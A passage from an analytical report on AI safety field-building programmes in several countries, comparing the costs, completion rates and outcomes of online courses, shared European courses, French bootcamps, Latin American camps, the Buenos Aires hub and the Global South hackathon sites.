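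Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot thinks the course got them into the field sooner and made them more useful, which is plausible but hard to measure, especially as the field was growing quickly. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else without the course. That is at most 6% of those accepted. The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total. If it changed the direction of 15 people, it cost about £10,000 for each, not counting any benefit to the rest.

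None of this shows how well the course works for students with no local group, because BlueDot's results combine them with working professionals and students who also belonged to clubs. Its total enrolment is not very informative either. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* counted over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses by the end of 2023. BlueDot now says it has trained 12,000 people, though a list of its courses from earlier in 2026 gave over 5,000 professionals. BlueDot does not say whether "trained" means finishing a course, and it gives no breakdown by country.

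### Language, time zones and connections

The early course was open to people worldwide but drew a fairly narrow group. Among those who gave their ethnicity in the 2021 survey, 70% were white, 4% were South Asian and 1% were Black, a figure that must represent one person. About 82% were men. The organisers reported that most participants lived outside Britain but did not list the countries.

About 83% of the people surveyed felt comfortable speaking in discussions. Some of the others mentioned a language barrier, feeling too junior or knowing less than other participants. The survey will have understated the language barrier, because people with weak English are less likely to apply, be accepted or fill in a form at the end. Local groups may translate BlueDot's own exercises and discussion plans, but BlueDot Impact (2026) warns that they may need the owners' permission to translate the readings.

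Time zones made scheduling difficult from the start. In 2021 the scheduling website showed people in India only one hour of each day, so the organiser had to collect their availability separately and enter it by hand. Talks by researchers averaged about 30 people, and those who didn't attend mostly cited the time of day or short notice. BlueDot has since written its own scheduling software and runs groups at many different times, which should help most people who have evenings free. National programmes such as AI Safety India's online cohort can avoid most of these scheduling problems.

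One participant's poor connection affects the whole group. In March 2024, after complaints about sound quality, BlueDot offered participants up to £30 for a better microphone, and seven people claimed a total of £261. That spring, 93% of confirmed participants attended their first session. Some of those who missed it had good reasons, including a storm that cut off one person's internet. The 93% figure excludes people who never applied because they had no reliable connection or quiet place for a two-hour call.

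The content can also feel distant. Some participants and one facilitator in June 2024 complained that the governance discussion centred on the United States. A student in Lima or Nairobi may finish the course with a good understanding of American policy but little idea of whom to approach at home.

### Research with SPAR

After an introductory course, a student without a local group can apply to SPAR, a part-time research programme run by Kairos. SPAR is fully remote, so students can work with an experienced researcher without moving. In autumn 2025 it had 309 participants in 55 countries working on 80 projects. Pathfinder, Kairos's support programme for campus organisers, reached only 11 countries that autumn.

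The gap exists because one capable student is enough to add a country to SPAR's list, whereas Pathfinder needs someone prepared to run a club. SPAR averaged fewer than six participants per country, and if they were spread as unevenly as usual, many countries probably had only one or two. Those participants may have had no one nearby to talk to about their work.

SPAR is also much harder to enter than a beginners' course. BlueDot's 30-hour project course, which includes weekly advice from a mentor, is a smaller first step for students who can already code.

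### How a graduate can start a local group

The first ten participants in 2021 were training to lead groups, and BlueDot's courses can still prepare students to do that. Graduates can apply to facilitate an online group, which gives them practice leading discussions and some pay. They can then teach the course in person where they live.

BlueDot Impact lets anyone run an independent version of its courses using its reading lists, exercises and discussion plans, provided they credit BlueDot and do not advertise the course as BlueDot's own. Its facilitator training materials and most of its software are also free. Participants in an independent version do not get BlueDot's certificate or access to its online community.

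Someone who has facilitated before can instead propose an official local group, for which BlueDot pays its normal rate. Every participant must pass BlueDot's usual selection, which rejects more than half of applicants. At that rate, a group of eight would need more than 16 local applicants. UBC's new group attracted more than 16 people in each of its first two terms, so a large university might manage this. A small college probably could not, and would do better with the independent version.

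A rapid grant from BlueDot Impact can fund either version. BlueDot's *Running versions of our courses (2026)* suggests using one for a venue, snacks or a stipend. The grants originally went mostly to computing costs for research, and the first 77 totalled a little over $50,000, or about $650 each, according to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. BlueDot then widened the scheme to events and community building. Its *Rapid Grants* page now lists a maximum of $20,000 and an average decision time of five days. It also reports a total of $4.3 million across 1,362 grants, which is about $3,200 each. At UBC's prices, weekly dinners for nine people over eight weeks would cost under 1,000 Canadian dollars.

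BlueDot cannot send these grants to 23 countries and territories, including India and China. Graduates there can use the free materials but have to find other funding for a room. BlueDot is also more likely to fund people it already knows, so someone it turned down for a course may also be at a disadvantage when applying for a grant.

A student organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, has shown that a first course needs few resources. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes eight weeks of in-person meetings using BlueDot's materials, with about nine people each week, mostly computer science students. The university's computer science society advertised the course, the effective altruism group contributed some money, and a second facilitator agreed to help the following semester. Online courses tend to miss students who like AI but do not know why its safety matters. Many of the Christchurch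 participants came with that background, so the organiser recommends spending the first week on why safety matters.

People can also move from a local group to an online course. The Turkish group AISTR modelled a five-week governance course on BlueDot's and received nearly twice as many applications as it had places. AISTR's *First Introduction Session* reports that some participants later got into BlueDot's own courses and some organised large reading groups.

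BlueDot estimated in 2023 that more than 100 local groups were using its syllabuses. Many were probably existing clubs that wanted a ready-made course, so the estimate does not show how many groups its graduates founded. Published accounts of someone going from online participant to facilitator to founder are hard to find. Graduates who would rather not organise a group alone can join a shared programme such as AI Safety Collab, which gives local groups a common course and helps them advertise it.

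## Continental Europe: local groups sharing one course

In early 2023 many European cities had AI safety researchers or a student club, but few of these researchers and clubs had much contact with those in other cities. Some of the researchers and organisers founded the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) to connect them, and launched it at an online meeting on April 5, 2023. They started with a map of people and groups working on AI safety, and a database where members could look for collaborators nearby.

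The founders wanted a European body partly because the European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and people who wanted to influence the law needed to find one another. Free travel within the Schengen area also makes it easy to hold an event for several countries. Volunteers ran the network at first, and they warned people interested in its future paid posts not to quit their jobs yet. They encouraged other regions to set up similar networks, as organisers in Latin America later did.

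ENAIS's main programme is now AI Safety Collab, a beginners' course that many local groups share. It grew out of a group in Stockholm.

### Who does what in AI Safety Collab

In most student groups, the introductory course takes most of the organisers' time. In The Field Building Blog's *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)*, Gergő Gáspár, a former director of ENAIS, compares the job to running a small educational charity and argues that one experienced team could do the repetitive parts for many groups.

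For the spring 2025 round, AI Safety Collab asked each group's organiser to fill in a three-minute form about six weeks before the course began, then join a call with the other organisers. The organiser copied an application form, made publicity from templates and spread the word locally. Amplify, a marketing organisation that Gáspár co-founded, helped with online advertising for free, though groups usually had to pay for the ads. After the course, the organiser was supposed to talk one-on-one with the keenest participants.

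The central team handles applications, scheduling, the Slack workspace and facilitator training. Participants meet weekly in groups of five to ten with volunteer facilitators. Each local group supplies enough facilitators for its own members if it can, and the central team tries to cover any shortage from the common pool. Students with no group nearby apply directly and join an online discussion. A local group with a free room and enough people can meet in person, but Gáspár has found this complicated to coordinate when six or more discussion groups run at once.

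In 2025 the course lasted eight weeks and was followed by an optional four-week project. Participants in the technical track read the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook that UBC's founders also used. Those in the policy track used BlueDot's syllabus.

A shared course leaves local organisers with less work. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* told them to expect two to ten hours a week while advertising the course, and no more than three once it began. The lighter workload matters most when a founder leaves. Gáspár suspects that some groups close because the remaining members want to continue but cannot spare ten hours a week. With a shared course, they could each lead a discussion and leave the administration to somebody else.

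BlueDot had already tried something similar and was less enthusiastic. One of its staff replied to Gáspár that adding a third party to a small course can create more work than it saves. Groups tend to want their own facilitators, a particular room, or different or translated readings, and somebody has to manage every exception. If a facilitator falls ill, the central team has to find a substitute and also keep the local organiser informed. The employee thought it would be better to build scheduling and admissions tools that groups could use without help.

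Gáspár answered that most groups would accept a standard course in exchange for the help, especially if they could not run one alone. An organiser from Australia and New Zealand added that scheduling took few hours but was unpleasant enough to put people off. The organiser expected national groups to benefit most and university groups least, because students on the same campus can easily meet in person. If so, the shared course is most useful to students scattered across a country, and a large campus club gives up more by joining.

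Another difficulty is that European universities start their terms at different times. Collab lets some groups begin in different weeks, and Gáspár suggests running several courses in parallel to cover the rest.

### Two rounds in Germany

AIS Collab Germany reported the most detailed results, which cover its courses in winter 2023 and summer 2024. In these figures, an active participant is anyone who attended at least one session.

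| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Active participants | 63 | 60 |
| Completions | 30 | 38 |
| Completions as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
| Completions as a share of active participants | 48% | 63% |

The course accepted nearly everyone who applied. In winter, almost half of those accepted never came, compared with about a quarter in summer. Higher attendance explains roughly half of the improvement in completion among applicants. The rest came from keeping more of the people who turned up.

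When Collab was recruiting local groups for its 2025 rounds, it advertised a 63% completion rate "in recent cohorts" (Evander H. and gergo, 2025, *AI Safety Collab 2025*). That matches the rate among active participants in the better of the two German rounds. Across both rounds, 55% of active participants and 34% of applicants completed the course. An organiser who receives 100 applications should therefore plan for about 34 graduates.

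People could complete the course without attending to the end. In winter, attendance fell from about 90% in the first week to about 40% (roughly 25 people) in the eighth, but 30 people completed the course. In summer, about 29 people were attending at the end and 38 completed it. The drop in attendance was similar to the one at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022. Hardly anyone in Germany did a project; there were fewer than five in winter and two in summer.

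AIS Collab Germany recommended compulsory exercises and stricter conditions for certificates. CeSIA, the French organisation that publishes the Atlas, now offers joint certificates to courses that use the textbook. To earn one, participants must attend at least 80% of sessions and submit a final project or equivalent, which few of the German participants would have managed.

Organising the course took between 610 and 680 hours for 68 completions, or about nine or ten hours each. AIS Collab Germany considers this similar to other introductory courses. If so, sharing the course had not yet reduced the total work per graduate, although it may have moved much of it away from local organisers.

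It is hard to know how many people the course brought into AI safety. About 18 of the 63 active participants answered the winter survey, and about half of them, or nine people, said they would not otherwise have engaged with the subject. In summer, about 8 of 60 answered, and about a quarter of them, or two people, said the same. If two more of the summer respondents had said so, the shares would have been equal. About a quarter of respondents in each round planned to pursue AI safety careers, which is four or five people in winter and two in summer. People who enjoyed the course were probably more likely to answer, and nobody can be sure what they would have done without it.

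If the percentages were right and applied to everyone who finished, the summer course would have produced more graduates than the winter one but fewer newcomers to the subject (nine or ten, compared with 15). Organising time per newcomer would have doubled, from under 20 hours to nearly 40. A course that attracts people who were already heading for AI safety can easily have a smaller effect despite a better completion rate.

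The respondents scored the feeling of community at about nine out of ten in both rounds, although most groups met online. When asked whether they would recommend the course, they gave lower scores of about 7.8 in winter and 7 in summer.

### Growth beyond Germany

In spring 2025 Collab received 372 applications, mostly through established local groups and with little advertising. It accepted 312 people and placed 236 in discussion groups. Based on the figures in AIS Collab Germany's report, applications had grown about 4.5 times since summer 2024, acceptances 3.8 times and active participants 3.9 times. These increases are smaller than the approximately fivefold growth the report describes.

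Even 3.9 is probably too high, because the 2025 figure includes everyone placed in a group, while the 2024 figure includes only those who attended a session. The same mismatch affects the report's claim that the share of accepted people who became active improved from 73% to 76%. The report also compares a German course with one open to the world.

The 2025 participants were spread over a wide area for a European network. Of the 234 whose locations are in the report, 32 were in London, 15 in Paris, 12 in Berlin, 10 in Moscow, 9 in Bengaluru, 8 in New York, 3 in Abuja, and 2 each in Kigali, Bishkek and Almaty. Budapest and Amsterdam had five each, enough for one small discussion group only if all five were free on the same evening and wanted the same track. Most cities had fewer, so the online places were essential.

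Collab had largely become another online course for people without a local group. That may be useful, because it is much easier to get into than BlueDot's main courses. In *Why not just send people to Bluedot (FBB#4)*, Gáspár (writing as gergo, 2025) reports that BlueDot accepted 28% of applicants to its alignment course that March and 47% to its governance course. Collab accepted 84% of applicants that spring. Gáspár also reports that many people who took AI Safety Hungary's online course had missed BlueDot's deadline or been rejected. BlueDot staff acknowledged that they sometimes reject promising people who write poor applications.

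A second course gives such people another chance. Gáspár estimated that Collab had served about 400 people by March 2025 for the price of a Zoom subscription, because volunteers did the work. Gáspár still advises sending most people to BlueDot unless a local group can serve them well.

Collab's later totals vary by source. CeSIA says Collab served more than 300 students in the second quarter of 2025, which fits the number accepted better than the 236 placed in groups. That October, the job advertisement *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (gergo, 2025) said that Collab had reached thousands of participants. But in 2026 the web page for Collab's newest course, the Better Futures Fellowship, listed 2,361 applicants and just over 1,000 participants across 11 courses. By that count, only applicants numbered in the thousands. The page also lists 173 trained facilitators,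 or about one for every six participants.

The report left the spring 2025 completion rate blank. In December 2025, ENAIS put completion in recent cohorts at 54%, without saying whether this was a share of applicants or of active participants. On the more favourable base, this would be close to the average for the two German rounds, so the larger course seems to have kept people about as well as the small one.

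For winter 2026, ENAIS cut the course to an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, from January 26 to March 1. This should raise the completion rate, since much of the dropout in Germany came after the first few weeks. A higher rate would not necessarily mean participants had learned more, because they would have half as many discussions. The shorter course also gives students less time to get to know each other, but it is easier to fit between exams.

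As in a student club, a few people do most of the central team's work. Gáspár left the director's job in 2025, and ENAIS advertised for a part-time replacement on a six-month renewable contract at €25 to €40 an hour. It could not afford to pay facilitators in the winter 2026 round. If Collab's small team left, dozens of groups could lose their course at once, rather than just the one campus that loses its course when a local club's organisers leave.

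The team has also started to serve people who already know the field. The Better Futures Fellowship covers how to make the long-term future go well if humanity survives. ENAIS scheduled it for August 31 to November 1 (*Applications Open*, 2026) and told applicants that it was not an introductory course. The fellowship uses the system built for beginners, so it may take little extra work to add, but it doesn't help a campus where nobody has heard of AI safety.

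### Dutch, German and Hungarian groups

Local groups differ much more than a common course suggests. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory updated in March 2026, lists groups in eight Dutch university cities, including Delft, Eindhoven, Utrecht and Maastricht. ENAIS has helped start a national network to connect them, and used *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)* to look for someone to lead a national organisation.

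AISIG, the group in Groningen, in the northern Netherlands, ran research groups without official support. Its *Research & Discussion Groups* invited students from bachelor's to doctoral level to join one of three groups in 2024–25. One studied interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside an AI model. Another covered governance and privacy, and the third covered the use of neuroscience to align AI with human values. Each group included at least one expert or experienced student and met every two weeks for about two hours in cafés and offices. The organisers hoped the groups would produce anything from a blog post to a published paper. They stated that the groups were not affiliated with the University of Groningen, so students presumably could not expect credit for the work.

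AI Safety Amsterdam is affiliated with the University of Amsterdam and offers a more direct route into research. A small team of AI master's students works on interpretability with a supervisor, and the group helps supervise master's theses on AI safety. It also runs a beginners' course, talks and a weekly lunch.

Theses provide serious work for people who finish the introductory course, which Georgia Tech's group had trouble finding. Master's students have to write a thesis anyway, with months set aside for it, and they need a supervisor whatever topic they choose. A club that can match a student with a sympathetic academic gets a research project without having to fund or manage it. However, students on a one- or two-year master's may leave soon after they become useful organisers, so a group made up of them has to find successors even faster than an undergraduate club.

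Gáspár began with a university effective altruism club in Budapest, which expanded to the city and then the country. AI Safety Hungary later split off from it and now runs courses, hackathons and individual mentoring for students and professionals. Its operations staff help run Collab, and it helped ENAIS start a group in Dublin. A national group can employ people who stay after their classmates graduate, and those people can then help other countries. Gáspár says this would have been impossible without first having paid work organising in Hungary.

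Germany has a national organisation as well as groups on individual campuses. AI Safety Saarland brings together Saarland University students from different disciplines and is open to people from elsewhere. Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory rates it as active and the groups in Aachen and Tübingen as very active, but lists those in Munich and Würzburg as inactive. Munich has two of Germany's best-known universities, so prestige and plenty of computer scientists are not enough to keep a group going. Smaller groups can also be hard to find. The directory gives no website for the student groups in Nijmegen and Trieste, so new students there might never learn that they exist.

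### University courses and bootcamps in France

France's best-known programmes began with students at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, who in January 2022 founded EffiSciences, a non-profit that encourages research on urgent global problems. Within about 18 months, it persuaded universities to let it teach AI safety for credit, which few student groups anywhere have managed.

*Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, describes a course of ten two-hour sessions taught at two of the ENS schools and in the MVA, a master's programme that trains many of France's leading AI researchers. The course covered what current systems can do, how they might become dangerous, and interpretability. About 40 students attended. Five wanted to develop their skills further, and two planned to teach the course the following year.

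The instructors did not think the course brought people into the field efficiently. Many of the students wanted an internship in France and couldn't find one in AI safety. Faculty support can give a subject credibility and a place in the timetable, but it doesn't create jobs. EffiSciences valued the course mainly for improving relations with the universities, and planned to offer its own internships.

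It had better results with a residential bootcamp called ML4Good. Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees spent ten days in a rented house in the countryside. At first they programmed for about seven hours a day, starting with the basics of PyTorch, a standard machine learning tool, and working up to building a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. In the evenings they discussed AI safety. Towards the end they read more and did small projects.

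EffiSciences judged that 16 of the 36 people at its first two French camps became highly involved in AI safety. The camps cost about €900 per participant, or about €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. EffiSciences estimated that they added the equivalent of 7.4 full-time people to the field. The organisers made these estimates themselves soon after the camps, and anyone willing to spend ten days on the subject was probably keen already. Still, a far larger share of participants became highly involved than at two EffiSciences hackathons, which reached about 150 students and got three highly involved, at a cost of around €12,000.

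Self-study worked worst. EffiSciences formed four groups of five students, most of whom had been to a camp, and left them to organise themselves. The remote groups had trouble scheduling meetings and soon stopped. Some participants lost motivation, and nobody asked for the help on offer. Georgia Tech's self-study groups had fared little better. A weekly meeting at the ENS, with a talk, a discussion and time to work together, did much better and grew from a couple of people to about 15.

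People from the first camp started a group in Lausanne, in French-speaking Switzerland, which then ran its own camp. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025) also lists camps in Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and Colombia. Open Philanthropy provided some of the funding, and its *ML4Good* records one grant of $140,382. By 2025 a camp drew 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places and cost about €30,000 on average, or around €1,500 a person. That is well above the early figure, though ML4Good now has paid staff.

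Today's camps last eight days and are free apart from travel. ML4Good (2026) prefers applicants who have taken a first step, such as completing a university or BlueDot course or attending a local group's events. Student groups can therefore send their keenest members to the camps, much as they can to SPAR, but those members don't need to be ready for research. The camps are less useful for starting a group where none exists, unless a participant goes home and founds one, as happened in Lausanne.

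### Working in English and getting into Brussels

The first ML4Good camp was for French speakers. EffiSciences soon decided to teach in English and open the camps to other countries, and was impressed by the people who applied. All the 2026 camps are in English, even those in France. A common language lets organisers fill a camp from several countries that each have only a few suitable candidates. Collab's online groups also depend on a common language, since a discussion between people in Paris, Berlin and Moscow will almost certainly be in English.

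English is less of an obstacle for master's students in AI, who already read research papers in it, than for a first-year law student who might be interested in regulation. EffiSciences kept French for its one-day introductions, which compressed the university course and each cost about €100 for food. This division seems sensible because students can first meet the subject in their own language and switch to English once they want to go further. Collab could do the same only if local groups supplied facilitators and translated readings, the kind of exception that BlueDot found time-consuming.

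European students also need different material on policy. AIS Collab Germany recommended adding readings on German and EU governance. The German course had trouble keeping up interest in policy. In winter 2023, 15 people completed the governance track and 15 the technical one, but in the summer only 6 of the 38 people who finished had taken governance. In 2025 ENAIS offered *Deep Dive*, a nine-week remote course on AI policy for people who had finished an introductory course.

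These students could work for the EU institutions without moving to Washington or San Francisco. ML4Good says some of its alumni have gone to the European Commission, and EU citizens can take a job in Brussels without a visa. But a student in Groningen or Budapest still needs to know which offices hire and whom to ask. In March 2025 Gáspár wrote that nobody in Brussels had the job of helping newcomers get into EU policy work. The organisation Talos was bringing early-career people to the city, but experienced professionals already living there had no obvious source of help. The proposed AIS Brussels would offer courses, career advice and introductions, and its organisers advertised for a founding director to work 20 to 40 hours a week.

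## Latin America: from student camps to a city hub

Latin America's first large AI safety programmes were camps held away from students' universities. In 2024, a student organiser in Rio de Janeiro could list only about five specialists in Brazil, too few to lead discussions on many campuses. A camp can select students from a whole country and bring in a few experts to teach them for a week. The region's busiest group today instead runs courses and events all year in Buenos Aires.

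### Condor Camp

Condor Camp began as a residential programme where Brazilian students discussed threats to humanity's survival, and later concentrated on AI. It ran three camps for Brazilians. *Condor Camp*, a news item from the Brazilian university FGV, describes the third, held in Mexico City in February 2024. For six days the students attended workshops, career panels and lectures on technical research and policy. They also planned projects to finish at home and went to a Latin American effective altruism conference.

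Condor Camp looked for talented students who were curious about AI safety but had no clear way into it. Seven of the 17 Brazilian places at the third camp went to students from one school, FGV's School of Applied Mathematics in Rio, and all seven held scholarships from the same centre. Rio has at least two schemes that pay living costs for students from across Brazil, usually science-olympiad medallists. Finding very able people through such schemes takes few resources. But many of these students would have had good opportunities anyway, and most Brazilian campuses have no such students.

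In 2024 Condor Camp reported that 32% of participants had shifted towards AI safety careers, 25% were helping to build the community and 23% had done some research. Only 4% held what it counted as AI safety positions, and it gave two examples: a research assistant at the think tank GovAI and a participant in SPAR, the part-time research programme. If there were no others, the 4% was two people out of about 50, and only one of them had a job in the field. Most participants were still students, though, and Condor Camp followed up the third group after only six months.

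Some of the effects were local. Two participants wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on it at FGV. Condor Camp also helped students in Rio found a group in July 2023. Within a year, 26 people had finished at least one of the group's three courses, and nine said they had changed their career plans. Eleven members had applied to Condor Camp, and five had been accepted.

The Rio group never became an official club. In mid-2024 its university told the organisers that it disagreed with the group's existence and stopped supporting it. The organisers concluded that the staff they had dealt with had not told everyone who needed to know about the group. A group at the University of São Paulo, founded at the same time as the Rio group, already seemed inactive.

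### A fellowship in Mexico City

The AI Futures Fellowship was longer and aimed at older students. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) invited applications for an eight-week program in Mexico City in January and February 2024. ITAM, a private Mexican university, hosted the program, and the fellows worked from an office in a fashionable part of the city.

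Applicants could live anywhere. The organisers expected most to be between the last years of an undergraduate degree and a first research post, and did not require experience in machine learning. Each fellow agreed a project with a mentor, who received $1,000 for about an hour a week and could work remotely. Fellows usually had to write a research report, but they could instead study a subject and summarise what they learned.

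The fellowship therefore took place in Latin America but was not specifically for Latin Americans. Open Philanthropy gave $390,155 for it and called it a global research programme. The organisers do not seem to have published how many fellows came from the region or what they did next, so its effect on AI safety in Mexico is unclear.

### How the two programmes ended

Both programmes had closed by 2026, and the reasons are poorly documented. The fellowship may have ended as planned, since its organisers had announced only one round.

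Condor Camp probably did not close for lack of money, at least at first. Open Philanthropy gave it $301,197 in June 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had stopped other projects in the region. Good Ventures' *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* records a second grant of $652,465.

By then the organisers had turned to other continents. They held a camp for 24 students in South Africa in November 2024, and Condor Camp's *Condor Global Southeast Asia* advertised a three-day camp in Singapore for the following month. One team member left before the South African camp, and local partners took over more of the work. A small team that moves between continents has to find new venues, speakers and partners each time, which makes it vulnerable when someone leaves.

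The South African camp cost $61,004, or about $2,500 a student. The number of participants who thought they knew too little to enter the field fell from 15 before the camp to eight afterwards, but the number worried about funding rose from five to ten. Some had probably learned how few paid positions there were.

ML4Good, a bootcamp that started in France, has continued the format. It worked with Condor Camp on a ten-day camp in Brazil, which *ML4Good Brasil applications open* (2024) advertised for July of that year. *ML4Good Colombia applications open* (2025) announced another for the following April, for people with some coding experience. Students can still go to a camp, but they need a local group when they return.

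### How the Buenos Aires hub works

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, or BAISH, has been that kind of group since 2024. It serves the whole city, though most of its activity centres on the University of Buenos Aires. Newcomers can start at a monthly social event, which usually draws 50 to 80 people, about half of them for the first time. More than 250 people belong to its WhatsApp community.

BAISH's *Our Programs* lists a 13-week beginners' course on Friday afternoons. Students read for two to three hours a week, meet for two and a half hours and finish with a small project. To get a certificate, they must attend seven of the nine sessions and complete the project. BAISH also asks for good English, which rules out some students at a Spanish-speaking university. Participants in Rio had named the language barrier as one of the worst parts of their courses.

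Students who want to continue after the course can come to a weekly workshop, where members reproduce recent research papers in code. A separate club meets every two weeks, and its members take turns presenting a paper and post the recordings on YouTube. Both meetings need a room and a few people who can read the papers, but no outside supervisor.

BAISH has run eight courses with BlueDot's material, using three BlueDot rapid grants. It lists $15,000 from these grants, or about $1,900 a course. Before that, it ran four similar courses and a research workshop. In total, just over 80 people have taken part, an average of six or seven per course or workshop, so most of the WhatsApp community has probably never taken a course.

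### Paying students to do research

The most ambitious step is AISAR, a six-month research fellowship for advanced students. Open Philanthropy granted $77,000 for the programme, according to the grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*. Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé organised it at the university's Institute of Computer Science to match students with established researchers there. Scholars work in person for 20 hours a week, receive $600 a month and have a computing budget. The first six took part in the second half of 2025, and BAISH has announced a second round with 15.

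A scholar's stipend is $3,600, less than the cost of one and a half places at Condor's week in South Africa, though computing and organisers' time are extra. The student works on one problem for half a year, and a researcher at the same university learns about AI safety by supervising the work. AISAR also advertised at least one of its seminars on a university mailing list, which could reach computer scientists who wouldn't go to a club's social event.

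BAISH credits its community with starting AISAR, although its website calls the fellowship a sister project. The two programmes overlap, so adding their results together would count some people twice. For example, BAISH's co-director Eitan Sprejer has been a full-time researcher through AISAR and another fellowship, according to BAISH's *Our Team*.

### Results and limits in Buenos Aires

BAISH reports that it was instrumental in placing five members in full-time AI safety jobs, including at Apart Research and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The five include directors of BAISH, who were presumably already committed to the field. Luca De Leo, the other co-director, had been involved in AI safety since 2016, eight years before BAISH began.

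Another 20 members got places on outside programmes. BAISH lists 25 places, so some members must have attended more than one programme. Eight were at ML4Good, which takes people who are fairly new to AI safety, and four were at SPAR. These results are good for a group about two years old, and better documented than those of most groups. But BAISH does not estimate how many of the 20 would have applied without it.

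BAISH lists seven works from June to November 2025, including papers on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted and on AI systems that debate each other. The research is concentrated among a few members: BAISH marks Sprejer or De Leo as its member on six of the works, and the seventh is a master's thesis. Three of the seven came from weekend hackathons run by Apart Research. AISAR's first scholars were still working when BAISH compiled most of this list, so their papers may broaden the range of contributors.

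Sixteen volunteers run BAISH, each with limited time. Its earlier grants for everyday costs could not be used for salaries, so the directors donated money to hire a part-time operations lead and some community managers. BAISH says it now most needs senior people who can work full time. It proposed to pay $3,000 a month for each full-time post, or $27,000 for one and a half posts over six months, and now lists a grant of that amount from grantmaking.ai. Six months is a short contract to offer anyone senior, and BAISH thinks the most likely cause of failure is not finding the right person.

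### A hackathon starts a group in Chile

To attract members more quickly, students at the Catholic University of Chile, in Santiago, launched their AI safety group in February 2023 with a hackathon, an event where teams compete to produce a project in a few days. They called it a "thinkathon" so that students who could not code would come. About 40 people attended in person and ten online, and they submitted 13 proposals. Just over half the participants were about to start university. Of the 26 people who answered a survey, 76% had never heard of AI safety before.

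The organisers knew few people in Chile with experience in the subject, so they found mentors abroad who joined by video. Participants rated the mentors' help at 4.4 out of 5. Other student organisations publicised the event and paid for most of the prizes. Food cost only about $20 per person.

Most teams chose problems that were far too hard. The organisers had included two open problems from an international research competition, including how to design an AI system that lets people switch it off. Some 77% of teams started on one of these two problems and soon got stuck. The teams that came first and third instead ran experiments on whether language models are honest. For beginners, the organisers recommended saying clearly how hard each problem is and asking for small advances.

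They also regretted saying little about their group during the hackathon and being slow to contact interested people afterwards. They had hoped the event would fill their introductory course, but they opened applications much later than planned. An event like this gives a new group a list of keen students, but the list quickly loses its value if the group has nothing to invite them to.

A similar event in Ribeirão Preto, Brazil, in December 2023 attracted 30 students but produced only three submissions, according to *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology*.

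### The Bogotá hackathon

In June 2026 Apart Research held its Global South AI Safety Hackathon at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and online. Teams had 48 hours to write a short research report. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026), a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon, describes organising the Colombian site in six weeks.

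Gelves used AI agents to build a website, find local technology groups on WhatsApp and draft messages to about 50 professors. These messages and some LinkedIn posts brought more than 3,000 people to the site. LinkedIn advertising worth $180 produced one application. 179 people applied for about 40 places. Gelves asked each applicant what problem they would work on and how they would begin, and preferred those who already knew something about AI safety.

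About 60 people were accepted and 33 came, to a large rented house where participants from other cities could also sleep. Twenty-five of them submitted a total of 11 projects. The event cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, and nearly half of the total went to food. Apart Research paid most of this and separately covered the judging and prizes.

These costs exclude the organisers' unpaid time. If Gelves had worked half time for six weeks at the salary BAISH proposes, they would have risen by about $2,100, or roughly 60%. Gelves had a full-time job, and thinks organisers' time now limits the group more than money or talent does.

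Some of the problems were practical. The internet connection was poor, and participants had to pay for their own computing. The strongest technical mentors could help only online, because most of Colombia's top technical specialists live abroad. The last day fell on the day of a national election, and one of the strongest applicants had to work at a polling station.

Of the 16 participants who answered a survey, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety. They answered soon after an exciting weekend, and Gelves advises readers not to rely on the figure.

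### What the results from 17 cities can show

The Bogotá teams won two of the six main prizes and two honourable mentions, out of 13 awards for 216 submissions. Apart Research had reserved three main prizes for Latin America, two for the Asia-Pacific region and one for Africa, so the Bogotá teams competed for their main prizes only against other Latin Americans. A third Colombian team, working remotely from Cali, won the region's other main prize.

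The overall rankings are better evidence, because they compare every submission. Gelves gives the number of projects from each site that finished near the top. These are the Latin American ones:

| City | Projects | In the top 5% | In the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Florianópolis | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mérida | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Guadalajara | 5 | 0 | 0 |
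| Santa Cruz, Bolivia | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Six of Bogotá's projects ranked in the top 20%, when about two would be expected with average results. The table cannot show how much of this was due to the event and how much to the choice of participants. Bogotá accepted about a third of its applicants, and two of the 13 people who answered a survey beforehand had already published work on AI safety. With so few projects, one strong team also makes a large difference.

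The two Mexican sites took a different approach. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65 of the 106 people who registered took part. None of the 65 had published research on AI safety. Free venues kept the cost to about $35 per participant. Their 19 projects ranked well below average, with one in the top 20% and four in the top half. Many participants had expected to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards research. A country with almost no AI safety researchers may still gain more from 65 beginners than from a smaller group of strong applicants, but the project rankings don't measure that.

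The full table in Gelves's post has a row for each of the hackathon's 17 sites. These rows cover 129 projects and leave out 87 others, which came from people elsewhere or from teams whose location was not matched to a site. Most rows rely on locations that participants entered themselves, while Bogotá's counts only teams in the house. The Mexican organisers count 19 projects, but the table lists 14 for Mérida and Guadalajara combined. Four of the six main prizes went to teams outside the 17 rows, so a team did not need a local site to win. The sites may matter more for bringing together people who will keep working afterwards.

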